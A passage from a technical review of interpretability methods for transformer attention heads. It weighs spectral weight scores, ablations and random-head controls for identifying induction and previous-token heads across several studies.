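Li suggests that several heads share the work, so the others compensate when one is lost. But if those heads could replace 5.2, removing its directional part shouldn't have hurt so much. Alternatively, the induction heads may not read what the other heads write. Li's weight measurements give this some support. Li measured how strongly the query-key operators of three induction heads in Pythia-410M respond to the output of every earlier head. Head 5.2 ranked first for all three, out of 128, 160 and 176 heads. Altering several previous-token heads at once would help distinguish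 the two explanations.

In Llama-3-8B, the head with the highest previous-token score is in the first layer, which Li considers too early to feed induction. But being in the first layer can't by itself rule a head out, because in a two-layer model the previous-token head that feeds induction has to be there.

Li ran a related test on GPT-2 small, replacing each head's $M$ in turn with its symmetric part. On ordinary text, this raised the loss by at most 0.02 for any head. On repeated tokens, it raised the loss from 0.21 to 1.77 for the induction head 5.1, and by about half for the previous-token head 4.11. None of the spectral scores predicted which heads needed their antisymmetric part (all correlations were about 0.1 or less), not even the directional fraction, which measures that part. The directional fraction does correlate with the previous-token score in this model, so it gives some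 information about where heads attend.

### Features that mark a role without being required for it

Showing that damage to a feature ruins a head doesn't prove that the head's job requires that feature. Li tested whether it does by training small models that couldn't use the feature. A penalty during training pushed either the antisymmetric part of $M$ or the directional rotary part almost to zero. The models had two attention layers with four heads each. In every training sequence, each token usually determined the next one by a rule that changed from sequence to sequence, so a model could only succeed by looking up what had followed the same token earlier.

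Every model learned the task and ended up with strong previous-token and induction heads, but the constrained models took longer.

| Positional scheme | What the penalty removed | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | Antisymmetric part of $M$ | 2.9 times (600 to 1,740 steps) |
| Rotary | Antisymmetric part of $M$ | 1.7 times |
| Rotary | Directional rotary part | 1.4 times |

With five random seeds per condition, the smallest possible p-value for such a comparison is 1/252, or 0.004. Both comparisons for the antisymmetric part had that p-value, and the p-value for the directional rotary part was 0.008.

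The rotary models with a symmetric $M$, which has no directional part, used their rotations to attend to the previous token. A symmetric head can favour the tokens one place back and one place ahead only together, but the causal mask hides the one ahead. The previous-token heads in these models had a directional fraction of about 0.005, more than 100 standard deviations below the value for random weights, yet they attended to the previous token just as the unconstrained heads did. A search for previous-token heads by high directional fraction would have missed all of them.

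A feature can therefore indicate a role in ordinary models without being necessary for it. Li separates three claims: a trained model can depend on a feature, training can reach solutions with that feature sooner, and the task can be impossible without it. The ablations support the first claim, and the delays support the second. None of the experiments supports the third, but the models are too small to establish that a large language model would learn an alternative as easily.

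A training-free score that is accurate in one family of models may therefore be inaccurate in another. Models trained with a different positional scheme, or with a penalty like Li's, could contain the same kind of head but with the opposite score. A null distribution can't be used to detect this, because it describes random weights, not the other solutions training might find.

### Removing labelled heads as a group

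If heads do share work, removing them one at a time will understate their importance. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* therefore removed a model's eight or nine strongest previous-token heads together, by setting their outputs to zero. It then tested induction on 2,000 sequences in which one random token appeared twice, and counted how often the model's top prediction was the token that followed the first occurrence. As a control, it removed randomly chosen heads. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

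| Model | All heads intact | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05 | 0.00 | 4.40 |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

The direction of the result agrees with the theory that induction heads depend on previous-token heads. But the models could barely do this task to begin with. OLMo's 1 percent is 20 correct sequences out of 2,000, so the whole effect in that model is the loss of those 20. Removing random heads more than doubled OLMo's accuracy.

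In OLMoE, removing random heads eliminated 73 percent of the model's accuracy, compared with 94 percent for the labelled heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* attributes the large drop from removing random heads to other induction-related heads in the layers it sampled, which would make the control too strict. If a fifth of the heads in those layers contribute to induction, a random set of four will include at least one of them 59 percent of the time. The result could equally mean that OLMoE is easy to disrupt.

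The control is also questionable because the same three percentages appear in the paper's separate test of induction heads, for which the paper removed only three or four heads per model, mostly from other layers. Two independent controls are unlikely to agree to two decimal places in all three models. If the paper reused the induction-head figures, the control removed at most half as many heads as the test it was compared with, mostly from the wrong layers.

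A single random draw is weak evidence. In a related test on Pythia 1B, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* removed a random set of 11 heads, and accuracy rose from 4 to 36 percent. Eight more random draws gave accuracies from 0.65 to 28 percent, and the paper found no consistent explanation for the increases.

In OLMo and OLMoE, some of the heads removed as previous-token heads also belong to the paper's group of induction heads. Pythia 1B is the only model in which the two groups share no heads, so it is the only one where the test isolates the previous-token step.

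A smaller model in the same paper, with 51 million parameters, gives much clearer evidence about heads sharing work. It learned to recall a code word from earlier in a story and was correct 84 percent of the time. Four first-layer heads attended strongly to the code word.

| Heads removed | Code words recalled (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 84 |
| Head 3 | 83 |
| Head 6 | 81 |
| Head 14 | 77 |
| Head 15 | 60 |
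| All four | 15 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 85 |

The losses from removing the four heads separately add up to 37 percentage points, but removing them together caused a loss of 69 points. Removing head 3 alone had almost no effect, although its attention to the code word was about 42 times its attention to an average position. A near-zero effect from removing a single head is therefore weak evidence against its label.

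### Random trained heads as a control

The control for an ablation test like this one is to remove the same number of randomly chosen heads from the trained model, which shows how much damage losing that many heads does, whatever their labels. An untrained network can't serve as the control because it can't do induction, so removing heads can't make it much worse. A labelled group can pass the comparison with the untrained network and fail the one with random heads, or the reverse. For example, heads that attend to the previous token but feed nothing important would score higher than the untrained network's heads, but removing them would do no more damage than removing a random group.

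Researchers also have to decide what the random heads should have in common with the labelled ones. Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied this choice in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, using Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. Researchers label a head "visual" if it sends a lot of attention to the part of an image that a question is about. Kadir and Sonntag computed this attention score in 12 ways, varying the wording of the question, the images, and the tokens whose attention they counted, and took the top 100 heads each time.

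They ran two tests on every set of heads. In the masking test, they blocked the heads' attention to the image and measured how much the model's probability for the correct answer fell. In the steering test, they forced the heads to attend to one quarter of an image grid and measured whether the model's answer changed to match that quarter. They compared each set with 20 random sets from the same layers, then with 20 more from those layers whose heads also attended to images about as much.

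| Control sets matched by | Beat all 20 when masked | Beat all 20 when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Layer and image attention | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The choice of control hardly affects the masking results, but it changes the conclusion about steering for a third of the sets. The closer match was easier to beat, even though its heads look more like the labelled ones. This may not mean much, because the steering scores of the random sets vary so widely. Single sets matched by layer scored from −0.34 to 0.84, while the labelled sets scored from −0.30 to 0.17. By chance alone, a set would beat all 20 controls once in 21 tries, so about 0.6 of 12 sets would do so. Four did, but they share many heads, so they are not independent successes.

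Kadir and Sonntag point out that two earlier studies of visual heads each used only one random set. Scores vary so much between random sets that a single set could make the same labelled heads look either excellent or useless. The results also depend on the strength of the steering. In a small trial with much weaker steering, two of the labelled sets scored 0.87 and 0.79 and beat all five of their random sets.

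The masking results are far more stable. Blocking attention to the image in the set of heads with the largest effect gave a score of 0.126, while 250 random sets from the same layers averaged −0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.007. Blocking 100 heads from attending to the image might do general damage to the model, so Kadir and Sonntag also masked random sets of 200 and 400 heads, which scored only 0.020 and 0.025.

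The 100 heads with the most attention to images overall would pass any baseline for image attention, but they scored −0.002, and the model answered just as well without their attention to the image. Whether a set was useful depended on which tokens the attention came from. All four sets chosen by attention from the words of the question beat their controls, but none of the four chosen by attention from the last token of the prompt did.

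### A language model that labels heads from their weights

Another way to test labels is to assign them without running the model, then measure what the heads do. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned the labels. Kundu trained three small transformers, each with four layers of six heads, to predict the next character of Python code, English text or Japanese in Latin letters. Kundu gave Claude the weight arrays from those layers, without the input and output embeddings, and asked it to identify the induction and previous-token heads. Claude could do calculations on the weights but was not allowed to run any part of the network.

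Kundu then ran the full models on repeated random characters and counted a head as an induction or previous-token head if its score was at least 0.3. To compare the two lists, the study used the F1 score, which combines the share of Claude's picks that were right with the share of real heads that it found:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{correct picks}}{\text{heads picked}+\text{real heads}}.$$

Over 15 runs, the mean F1 was 0.70 for induction heads and 0.78 for previous-token heads. Each model had only one induction head by this measure, and Claude named it every time but lost points by also naming others. For the Python model, it always named four heads, so its F1 was $2\times1/(4+1)$, or 0.4. The extra heads in the Python and English models had measured scores of only 0.03 to 0.19, but every head Claude named had a higher induction score than every head it left out. Claude had ranked the heads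 correctly but set the cut-off too low, which is the problem that a threshold from a null distribution is meant to solve.

Claude's characteristic error with previous-token heads had a different cause. It never found the strongest one in the Python model, which is in the third layer and has a score of 0.66, because it concluded that previous-token heads must be in the first layer. They have to be there in a two-layer model, but they can be in later layers of a deeper one. Claude relied on a similar expectation when Kundu asked which language each model had learned. It answered "English" in all 15 runs, even though its measurements of the Python model suggested a larger character set than English would need.

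Errors of this kind make an untrained control especially important, since a reader with strong expectations might find induction heads in random weights. Kundu tested 10 untrained networks, and Claude recognised all of them as untrained. But those networks were for playing games and drawing shapes, and none was a transformer whose heads Claude had to name, so the study doesn't show how often Claude would label a random head. Claude also often recognised the untrained networks from the exact range of their initial weights. Shuffling trained weights would remove that clue and make the test harder.

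Another control in the game and drawing experiments rearranged each trained network's hidden units without changing what the network computes. Kundu concluded that this control was close to trivial, because Claude read the weights row by row and column by column, and the rearrangement kept the same values in each input row and output column. Shuffling a head's query and key dimensions together has the same weakness, because it leaves $M$ unchanged.

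The F1 scores are good evidence that these weights contain enough information to find induction heads. They are weaker evidence that this holds for larger models, because the test covered only three networks with 24 heads each, and repeated runs on one network tend to produce the same errors.

### Whether ablation makes null baselines unnecessary

Ablation changes the model directly. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of the field, calls causal intervention essential for telling correlation from causation in the study of attention. One could argue that ablation makes null baselines redundant, because if removing a head ruins induction, the score of a shuffled copy of that head hardly matters.

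This is right when the only question is whether a model relies on a given head for a given task. A careful ablation answers that question, and a null distribution for the head's attention score adds nothing. But a label describes what a head does, and a head can be important because of many different jobs.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) gave GPT-2 small four random words followed by the first three of them again, and measured the probability of the fourth word coming next. Huang removed each of the 144 heads in turn, picked the five with the largest effects on half the examples, and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had an average effect that large, nor did any of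 1,000 sets from the same layers.

This task calls for induction, yet the five heads include none of the three that Li treats as GPT-2's standard induction heads. Three of the five are in the first layer, where an induction head can't exist. Huang doesn't claim that the five heads perform induction, and the evidence that they matter specifically for copying is weak. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic problems by 0.14 (p = 0.078 against random heads). In a larger repeat, the difference fell to 0.06 (p = 0.27). An attention score would have better identified which heads perform induction, and a null baseline would have shown which attention scores were above chance.

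Ablation errors can also be hard to notice. Huang found existing code that zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together, which removed a bit of every head instead of one whole head. Its effects had a correlation of only 0.06 with those of a correct ablation, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. Huang also shows that measuring accuracy can hide an effect. GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its score. It got 99.5 percent right on the copying task, so ablating a head could make it much less confident without changing its answers. The low accuracies in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* similarly leave little room for a drop, a problem that log-probabilities would have avoided.

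Even a correct ablation sets a head's output to a value that didn't occur in training, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input. Huang suggests replacing the output with its average or with its value on another text, but didn't test either.

Causal methods can also find structure where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which methods for explaining neural networks, including some that intervene on the network, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics detected responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network and testing the trained result against it. It calls this a low bar, because a result can beat a random network and still be only one of several explanations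 that fit equally well.

The same paper describes the opposite failure, in which a network has several ways to compute the same answer and removing one changes nothing. If researchers kept only the labels that an ablation confirmed, they would discard those of heads like head 3 in the code-word model. An attention score above its null would at least show that such a head attends as labeled.

An ablation effect is also a score, and it can be noisy, as Basavaraj and Kumar found for single heads in Pythia-160M. Using it to pick out the heads that matter from a whole model therefore requires a null distribution and a correction for the number of heads, as with attention scores.
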